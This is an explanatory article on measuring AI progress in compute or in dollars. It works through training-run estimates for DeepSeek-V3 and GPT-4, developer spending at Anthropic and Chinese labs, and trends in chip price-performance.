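# Measuring AI progress in compute or in money, and how the choice changes forecasts and safety arguments

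## What compute figures and spending figures each count

Building and running an artificial intelligence (AI) system both take a large amount of computation, or compute. Researchers and governments therefore often judge how fast the field is moving by how much compute it uses. A compute figure counts the calculations, or the chips that perform them, while a spending figure counts the dollars they cost. The two grow at different rates because the price of computation changes, and over the long run it has mostly fallen. As a result, a forecast of growth in dollars can look quite different in calculations, and a legal limit fixed in one unit changes over time in the other.

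### One training run in operations and in dollars

Training produces a model by feeding it text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because both compute and spending figures exist for it. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

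The usual unit for the work in a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data defines as a single arithmetic calculation such as an addition. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per active parameter per token. For a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

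The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a variant of Nvidia's H100, by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Because the rent is assumed, the total is an estimate rather than a record of what DeepSeek paid. It also excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the report notes.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that the same run would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 million chip-hours and $2.9 million. Its figures for operations and chip-hours are within about a tenth of those in the first estimate, but its dollar figure is roughly half as large. Nearly all of that gap comes from the price of a chip-hour, which is about $1.16 in this estimate and $2 in the first.

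*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the open model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, because its developers thought elapsed time gave a fuller picture of the work required than a single dollar figure. It then adds that the run would cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour.

Some compute figures are estimated from spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI, lists 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. Epoch derived that figure from company comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine. Dividing the listed FLOP by the dollars to find the price of compute would therefore only recover the price Epoch assumed.

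### Counting chips

FLOP is a suitable unit for a finished training run, but analysts usually measure the capacity of a company's or country's stock of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The amount of work chips do also depends on how long they run, which can be measured in H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took 246 million H100-hours, which it prices at $490 million.

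An idle chip counts as much as a busy one in a total of H100-equivalents, and another company may be using a chip that its owner is not. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own.

Peak operations are also a poor guide to some kinds of work. In agentic inference, where a model carries out long tasks in many steps, chips must hold and move a lot of data, so memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the growth of the world's capacity for such work at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. A Russian news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that on Epoch's index one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the inference work of eight older H200s, though its lead in peak operations is far smaller.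 But when Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. So "compute grew 2.6-fold" and "compute grew 4.6-fold" can both fairly describe the same chips in the same year.

Price-performance, the computing performance that one dollar of chips buys, links compute figures to spending figures. It varies with who buys the chips and when. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so the same 100,000 H100s would have cost $3.0 billion at the earlier price and $2.6 billion at the later one. Epoch also states its price-performance trend in constant (inflation-adjusted) dollars, because the improvement looks slightly smaller in nominal dollars.

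Who buys a chip affects performance per dollar more than the inflation adjustment does. In Epoch's data for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia, which includes Nvidia's profit. An outside buyer would not have got Google's price, so some of the TPU's apparent engineering advantage comes from this difference in whose profit is counted.

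### From money to ability

Price-performance determines how many operations a budget buys, and algorithmic progress determines how capable a model those operations can produce. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the simple case in which developers need half as much compute each year for the same result, so "effective compute" doubles every year.

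Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. The whole chain is then

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

with algorithmic efficiency set to 1 in the base year. Dollars cancel, and the answer comes out in FLOP of base-year quality. (Chip price-performance alone does not supply the middle term. One also has to know how long the chip lasts and how much of its peak speed the software achieves.) Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, draw the same chain with general functions in place of multipliers. That is the safer form, since a better algorithm need not help a small run and a huge one by the same factor.

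Because the terms multiply, their growth factors do too. In an invented example, spending doubles in one year, operations per dollar rise by half, and algorithmic efficiency triples, so effective compute grows 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times. Adding the percentages (100, 50 and 200) would give growth of 350%, or 4.5 times, which is half the correct figure. The base-10 logarithms of the growth factors do add (0.30 + 0.18 + 0.48 ≈ 0.95, the logarithm of 9), so an analyst can use them to work out how much each factor contributed. Here algorithms account for half the growth, spending for about 32% and cheaper hardware for about 18%.

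Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of growth in effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They started with an existing estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They found that, over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks, fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about a fifth of that rise, or 1.4 of 6.9 orders of magnitude.

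Hernandez and Brown rightly called their estimate of effective compute the more speculative part of their paper. The 25-fold efficiency gain they used comes from image classification, but the largest runs of 2018 included systems for playing games. The method also cannot account for the first appearance of an ability, because there is no earlier run to compare it with. They thought this second problem was the larger one and concluded that 25 was probably too low. Unlike a count of FLOP, a figure for effective compute therefore always depends on a judgement about which tasks represent "ability".

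Compute and spending are both inputs to AI development, but one can also measure outputs directly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, which indicates how well they predict text.

### The case for each unit

Supporters of measuring AI progress in compute compare operations to dollars. Dollars are a poor way to compare wealth across countries or centuries, but within one place and period the person with more dollars is generally richer. Similarly, supporters argue, among models that share a general architecture and the best current training methods, the one trained with more operations will be more intelligent. They add that the total number of operations is a fair measure of what a model has learned, because almost all of them go into pretraining, the long first stage of predicting text, and very few go into the later tuning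 that makes the model useful.

"Local" here means that algorithmic efficiency in the formula above is held constant. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that it doesn't stay constant for long. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of the same year and broad type, took 30.84 million H100-hours and performed no better than DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million H800-hours. The premise about pretraining has also become less accurate. It fits DeepSeek-V3, for which post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million hours, or under 0.2%. For Olmo 3 a year later, pretraining was still the majority, but the share of post-training was no longer trivial. Operation counts are still better than dollars for ranking models within one developer's line, since they leave out the price of chips, but across developers they are a rougher guide than the analogy implies.

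Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat computers as capital, meaning durable goods that help produce other things, in this case research. Economists normally add up capital in money, but Douglas and Verstyuk defend in a footnote measuring it in units directly relevant to production. A researcher with a computer twice as fast can run twice as many experiments, whatever the computer cost, and a fall in its price doesn't reduce how much it can compute.

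Hernandez and Brown measured FLOP, but they also gave reasons to measure money. They wrote that institutions eventually care about the dollar cost of training, and that spending is what an organisation's leaders can control. A dollar figure also includes savings that a FLOP count misses, such as those from cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip. In one public contest, entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy, over a different and longer period.

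Spending figures also show what a developer gave up. A company that spends a billion dollars on chips cannot spend it on salaries. A compute figure doesn't show this sacrifice, because 10²⁵ operations require a far smaller one in a year when compute is cheap. Who can take part also depends on money. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027, which bears directly on how many organisations could pay. If the projection had been in FLOP, readers would have had to look up the price of compute to judge this.

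Money is a good measure of access to chips only where it can buy them. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips, and never money.

### A check to apply to any claim

Neither unit is right in general. A claim about what a run can produce usually needs physical units, and a claim about who will pay for the run usually needs dollars. Many published arguments start in one and finish in the other, and a short check will catch most of the slips:

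1. Name the quantity that the argument depends on: operations in one run, chips in stock, research output, or what a particular organisation must pay.
2. Name whose price the conversion uses, and from which date.
3. Restate the claim in the other unit.
4. See whether the conclusion survives.

DeepSeek is said to have trained its model with about a tenth of the resources behind Llama 3.1. The claim covers only the final training run, for which the chip-hours differ by a factor of 11. At $2 per chip-hour for both models, the dollar figures differ by the same factor. Llama's H100s and DeepSeek's H800s may rent for different amounts, but an H100-hour would have to cost a small fraction of an H800-hour to close the gap. The claim therefore holds in both chip-hours and dollars if DeepSeek reported its hours honestly, which some people have doubted.

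The claim that anyone with $6 million could have done the same is weaker, because it depends on the full cost of developing such a model, and DeepSeek's total excludes the research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research and development compute spending at three other companies, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. At those ratios, the rest of the compute spending is three to nine times the cost of the final runs. The ratio in FLOP would differ, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. A latecomer who copies published methods can avoid some of that spending, though nobody has a good figure for how much.

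Douglas and Verstyuk estimate the stock of computing capital by multiplying American investment in computers by the operations per second that a dollar bought, then subtracting depreciation. This stock roughly doubles every two years. In their model, research output varies with compute raised to the power 0.2, so output doubles every ten years, which is about how fast papers and patents have grown. From this they conclude that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, is the dominant driver of AI progress.

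Douglas and Verstyuk report that nearly all the growth in their computing stock comes from falling prices, and that investment itself grew far more modestly. If capital were measured in dollars, the same equation would leave most of the growth in papers to be explained by the number of researchers or by an unexplained rise in productivity. Their conclusion therefore depends on measuring capital in operations, which is the better unit here because experiments run on operations. But they built the physical series from investment data and a price index, so any error in the index carries over into the stock. They also assumed that AI took a constant share of all computing, while the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. Their argument depends on the amount of compute used for AI research, and their series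 probably understates its recent growth in either unit.

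## Estimating the compute and the cost of one model

### Counting the operations

Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in two ways, from the model's size and amount of training data or from the chip-hours, because DeepSeek published all three figures.

The estimate from the model, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, uses the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Two of the six come from running the model, where each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. In a dense model every parameter is active for every token, so the compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 isn't dense, so an analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too many.

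The estimate from the chips multiplies four quantities:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. DeepSeek reported the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran, which was 2.788 million H800-hours, or 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, whose peak Epoch AI gives as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the chips had run at that speed throughout, they would have performed 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 17%.

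That looks low because it is measured against the chips' peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Their 16-bit peak is half as high, and measured against that, utilisation is 33%, which is ordinary for a large run. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit peak and 7.9 × 10²⁴, about twice as much, using the 8-bit peak.

When a developer has published the model's size and data, the rule of six is usually the more precise method. It leaves out some smaller operations and any work lost to restarts, so its estimate may be off by about a tenth. The hardware method includes the lost work but depends on a utilisation figure that few developers publish.

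Estimates become much less certain for GPT-4, released in March 2023, because OpenAI has not published its size, data or hardware. Outsiders have to estimate each input, and the errors multiply. If the parameter count and the token count could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, their product could be wrong by a factor of 2.25 at worst, or about 1.8 if the two errors are independent. The hardware method has more inputs that could be wrong, but when developers had not disclosed the type and number of chips or the length of a run, Cottier and colleagues could often find them in press reports.

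### Three prices for GPT-4

The price of a training run depends more on chip-hours than on FLOP, so a cost estimate usually starts from the hardware. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways to estimate the cost and applies them to GPT-4 and other models.

Their preferred method charges the run for the value its hardware lost while training was under way, plus electricity. They begin with what the hardware cost to buy. A chip needs a server around it, which multiplies its price by about 1.64, and a network between servers, which multiplies it by another 1.23. A chip sold for $10,000 therefore stands for about $20,000 of equipment. They then assume that equipment loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar. The charge to one run is

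amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous rate that corresponds to a 28% annual loss. The electricity bill is chip-hours multiplied by the power each chip draws, the data centre's overhead for cooling and distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only $40 million, including energy. To see how such a large gap can arise, suppose the chips were two years old when training began and the run took 100 days. The equipment would have lost $380 million of its value before the run, leaving $420 million. It would lose about $37 million more during the run and still be worth about $380 million at the end. If the owner had used the chips for other work in those two years, the earlier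 loss should be charged to that work. If the chips had stood idle, no model's amortised cost would include that loss.

On average across the models studied, AI chips made up 44% of this amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

The second way is to multiply chip-hours by a historical cloud rental price. This requires far less information and gives estimates about twice as high on average. At that ratio, the estimate for GPT-4 would be about $80 million. Cottier and colleagues explain that cloud prices include energy and networking, but many developers own their hardware or rent it under private agreements that cost less than the public rate. A rental price also has to cover the provider's profit.

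The third way covers the whole development of the model, so they added the pay of research staff and the compute for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The extra compute raised the hardware cost of GPT-4 from $40 million to $90 million. They estimated total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, based on evidence from GPT-3, two open models of similar size and Meta's AI infrastructure. The geometric mean of that range is about 2.2, which is also about the ratio of $90 million to $40 million. So the larger figure mostly reflects the assumed multiplier and adds little independent evidence about what OpenAI spent on experiments.

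The staff estimate is no more certain. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4. If each worked a fifth of full time, at a full-time rate of $330,000 a year (the paper's median assumptions), they would cost about $19 million a year.

Across GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, staff made up 29–49% of development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. If GPT-4's $90 million of hardware was 47–64% of its total, the model cost about $140 million to $190 million to develop. The staff share falls to 19–33% without equity pay, which is hard to value at a young company. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google's own chips are cheap for Google, which makes staff a larger part of the total.

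The same final training run can cost $40 million, $80 million or $800 million, depending on what is counted. The amortised cost, $40 million, is the value the owner's hardware lost. A customer without a private deal would have paid roughly $80 million to rent that hardware, and buying it before training could begin took $800 million. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of training and purchase cost for studying barriers to entry, which seems right. All of their figures leave out the data-centre building and the cost of acquiring data.

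The dollar and compute estimates also share any error in chip-hours. If an analyst overstates GPT-4's chip-hours by 50%, a hardware-based FLOP estimate and an amortised cost estimate both rise by 50%, and their ratio stays the same. The cost per operation can therefore be more certain than either the total cost or the number of operations.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's published cost of $5.576 million covers only the final training run, at rental prices. Checking it requires checking the number of chip-hours, the price per chip-hour and the costs it excludes.

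The chip-hours are plausible. DeepSeek released the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but the token count and chip-hours are the company's own claims. The reported chip-hours are consistent with a utilisation of 33%. If the run had taken three times as long, utilisation would have been about 11%, which would be poor for any large run. This check doesn't cover failed or experimental runs.

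The assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour was also close to the market rate. According to Epoch AI, one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and a large customer with a long contract could expect to pay less. The run would have cost $8.4 million at $3 an hour and $4.2 million at $1.50.

One can also price the run by the amortised method. Take Epoch's 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100 and add the server and network, which makes about $60,500 per chip. If the chips were 18 months old at the start, the run used up about $3.8 million of their value. Epoch's figure of 1.45 kilowatts for each installed H100 implies about 4 million kilowatt-hours, or $0.4 million at an assumed ten cents each. The total is $4.2 million, three-quarters of the rental figure. (H800s may have sold for a different price, so this is only a rough calculation.)

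Buying the hardware would have cost far more. Completing 2.788 million chip-hours in two months takes about 1,900 chips, worth $115 million with their servers and network. That is a minimum for DeepSeek's total hardware spending, because the company also needs chips for experiments, other models and users. DeepSeek's technical report gives no total for the company's hardware, and nobody can work one out from the cost of a single run.

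With the excluded research added, all the compute for developing the model would cost $6.7 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, if we apply the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 from Cottier and colleagues. It would cost $24 million to $56 million if the final run took 10–23% of research compute spending, as Denain and Wu found for final runs. The second range is higher because Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers ran in a period, including work on models that it never released. Neither range includes staff costs.

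| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $4.2 million (calculated) |
| Final run, rented | about $80 million (from the average ratio) | $5.6 million at $2 an hour |
| Buying the hardware for the run | $800 million | $115 million (calculated) |

In each row of the table, GPT-4 cost between 7 and 14 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Comparing DeepSeek's rental figure with GPT-4's purchase cost gives a factor of 143, and nearly all of the difference comes from mixing two kinds of cost. Even the smaller factors partly reflect DeepSeek training its model about two years later on better chips, as well as its skill.

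### From one run to a developer's year

A company's accounts cover many training runs and the cost of serving users, so they don't show the cost of any one model. The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three developers, in millions of dollars and as shares of the total.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
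| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | (counted under staff) | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute was the largest expense at all three companies. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* says this was probably also true of OpenAI, but that reports on its finances were too unclear to include. The columns cover twelve, nine and six months, so only the shares are comparable.

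The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from their IPO documents. Epoch pieced together Anthropic's from press reports of its projections in December 2025. It added an expected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses of $9.7 billion. It estimated inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went on serving customers. Staff and other costs are the remainder.

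Anthropic has since filed for its own initial public offering. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which imply operating costs of about $12.65 billion. That is $3 billion more than Epoch's total. Part of the gap may exist because the projected loss left out depreciation and amortisation, which an operating loss includes. Paying staff in shares may explain some of the rest.

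The filing also gives compute spending directly, with later updates. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the first half at $8.95 billion, which leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter. The third-quarter figure agrees with Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of nearly $10 billion, listed in *The finances of AI*.

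These numbers support Epoch's compute figures for 2025, even though its total was too low. CNN Chile reports that third-quarter compute spending rose 382% in a year, so it must have been about $2.0 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half of that year. Epoch's $6.8 billion for the full year would then leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible given the earlier quarters. Most of the $3 billion missing from Epoch's total is therefore probably not compute spending.

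Epoch AI also multiplies the latest quarter by four to give an annualised figure of close to $40 billion, but Anthropic may spend less than that in 2026. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about $29 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown 4-fold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's 3-fold. A 2026 total of $29 billion would also imply growth of about 4-fold a year for Anthropic since 2023, while $40 billion would imply 4.5-fold.

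The increase in Anthropic's compute in the third quarter is harder to estimate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) says that customer demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked 12 to 18 months ahead, and that the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices. If the whole $5 billion fell in that quarter and the premium was 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the quarter's $9.86 billion would have bought what $8.2 billion buys under long-term contracts. Spending would still have risen steeply, but part of the rise would have come from higher prices.

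The total also does not show how much Anthropic spent on training. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending, while training, research and internal use (including Anthropic staff working with Claude) took at least 66%. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and has not said how it divides them, so a FLOP estimate for any one model cannot be based on these accounts.

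A further difficulty is that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much larger in reported spending than in estimated capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of that year at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch AI offers several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, so the year-end count would include all of it but the bills would cover only a few months of its use. Anthropic also uses more of the cheaper chips that Amazon and Google design, and the two sources may have counted different things. OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capacity could also be too high.

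Developers differ in whether they pay for the compute used when cloud companies sell access to their models. Anthropic pays for this compute and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's sales of its models and recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch thinks the treatment of such sales could change its compute estimates for these developers by 10–25%.

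### Purchases, rent and promises

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent their chips, so the purchase usually appears in another company's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The owner records the $38 billion as capital expenditure during construction. If the owner then spreads it evenly over five years, the yearly cost is $7.6 billion, or $8.5 billion with running costs. This is a simplification, because buildings last longer than chips. A developer that rents the whole site records only the rent, which covers these costs and the owner's profit.

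Adding the cloud companies' capital expenditure to the developers' compute bills would therefore count the same chips twice. The capital expenditure also can't be used as an estimate of those bills, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to work other than frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

Commitments are an even less direct measure of compute in use. In its updated filing, Anthropic disclosed contracts worth about $895 billion, over 20 times its annualised compute spending. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, so about half the total pays for compute after 2030. Only the $69.8 billion is comparable to an annual spending rate, and it is less than twice the current rate.

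The total for commitments also depends on which promises are counted. CNA reported more than $500 billion with six partners, based on the first filing, while Tom's Hardware calculated roughly $800 billion for chip capacity. Hindustan Times notes that the $895 billion leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar amount. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, so some of the money may never pay for any computation.

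Before comparing one reported figure with another, a reader needs to know:

1. Whether it covers a final training run, the whole development of a model, or everything a company did in a period.
2. Whether the dollars are a purchase, an amortised cost, rent or a future commitment, and over what working life any amortisation runs.
3. The dates, and whether someone has multiplied a shorter period up to a year.
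4. The price per chip or chip-hour, who paid it, and whether it is a record or an assumption.
5. Whether it includes energy, networking, staff, payment in shares, and compute that a partner runs.
6. For a count of operations, whether it comes from the model or from the chips, with the active parameters and tokens in one case and the number format and utilisation in the other.

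## Converting between compute and money, and splitting a trend

The cost of one run depends on which chips the developer used and how their cost is counted. To convert a trend across many runs, an analyst needs to know how many operations a dollar buys on average and how that number changes from year to year.

Most conversions start from chip price-performance and allow for how hard and how long the chips work:

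operations per dollar = (peak speed ÷ price) × utilisation × working life

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses this formula with a utilisation of 35% and a working life of two years. Under those assumptions, an H100 that costs $26,000 and performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second delivers about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses up about $12 million of chips. With a working life of four years, the same run would cost about $6 million. Growth rates are more reliable than these absolute figures, because an assumption that is wrong by the same factor every year doesn't change the ratio between years.

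### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI has calculated the average price-performance of AI chips for each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the total performance of the chips sold in the quarter by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured a chip's performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip operates on. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so it scores the same in both formats.

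Dividing total performance by total spending weights each chip by its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on chips, including $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300. A dollar spent on the GB300 bought 2.33 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price. For Google's TPU v6e the ratio was 5.88, but buyers spent only $1.6 billion on it. The weighted average for the quarter is about 2.3, almost the same as the GB300's figure. A simple average of the six groups of chips in Epoch's table would be about 3.0, which overstates what a typical dollar bought.

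Epoch AI's fitted trend shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. In nominal dollars, the growth is 45% a year. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower figure, about 40% a year, because performance per dollar dipped after the first quarter and levelled off towards the end, while the fitted line uses all twelve quarters.

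Growth was also very uneven. It was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The H100's performance per constant dollar rose by only a quarter over the whole period, so most of the growth came from buyers moving to newer chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024, so neither year's growth was close to 49%. Extending the 49% trend assumes that new generations will keep arriving as often as they did in these three years, and with gains as large.

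The series also has limits as a measure of working compute. It counts chips when they are sold, though some may wait months for a data centre. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets. It also uses a single fixed price for every chip except the H100 and H200, so it misses later discounts on the others.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

Epoch's previous estimate was a gain of around 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*), and another Epoch series, for leading data-centre chips, put it at about 37%. After five years, a fixed budget would buy 3.7 times as much performance at 30% a year, 4.8 times at 37% and 7.3 times at 49%.

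Much of the gap comes from the different periods the estimates cover. Rahman published the 30% estimate in October 2024, and the first Blackwell sales in Epoch's table are from the last quarter of that year, so the estimate could not include the jump that followed.

The leading-hardware series also uses a different price. Epoch AI divided the cost of a whole eight-chip Nvidia server by eight, then adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices. If the other parts of a server improve more slowly than the chips, including them lowers the growth rate. This series suits someone who has to buy complete servers.

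The choice of chips matters over longer periods. In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 models of graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI training, released between 2006 and 2021:

| Chips included | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Yearly growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 models | 2.46 years | 33% |
| 26 models common in AI research | 2.07 years | 40% |
| The best value in each month | 2.95 years | 26% |

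The difference in doubling time between all chips and those common in AI research was not statistically significant. Epoch suspected that some of it came from laboratories choosing better chips over time, rather than from the hardware itself improving faster. Epoch settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called anything under two years implausible on that data. Its later estimate of 1.7 years is below that limit, although the 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years includes it.

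The newer series deliberately counts a switch to better chips as a gain. This is right for converting a budget into compute, because a buyer who switches does get more compute for the money, but it would be wrong for measuring how fast chip engineering improves.

Within 2023–2025, the choice of chips barely changes the trend. Refitting it to Epoch's quarterly table without the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China, gives about 51% a year. Using only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 gives about 50%. The 30% and 49% figures therefore differ mainly because they cover different years.

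In the 2022 study, performance per dollar doubled every 2.30 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 2.46 years for 32-bit. A developer who switches from 32-bit to 16-bit can also get a large one-off gain. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic when it runs on tensor cores, which are circuits built for neural network calculations. An analyst who compares an old chip's 32-bit speed with a new chip's 16-bit speed would count that whole gain as hardware progress.

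Epoch's newer series avoids this by multiplying speed by the number of bits, but it doesn't count the saving from using fewer bits. A developer who moves a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same H100s, while the chips' measured price-performance stays the same.

### How much of the growth was spending

Once both trends are available, an analyst can split growth in compute into growth in spending and growth in operations per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020 in the compute used to train frontier language models, and 3.5 times a year in training costs. Dividing 5 by 3.5 implies that each dollar bought about 1.43 times as many operations every year. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for about 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper operations for about 22%.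 (This split is a calculation from Epoch's two figures.)

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute trend is growth of 4- to 6-fold a year. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year throughout, spending would account for about 90% of the growth at the lower end and 70% at the upper end.

The implied 1.43 is close to the measured 1.49 for chip price-performance, but the match is weak confirmation. Epoch dates the compute trend from 2020 but the price-performance trend from 2023, and price-performance was nearly flat for the first half of that shorter period. The 1.43 also includes everything else that changed the cost of an operation, such as higher utilisation or a different way of spreading the purchase price over the chips' working life.

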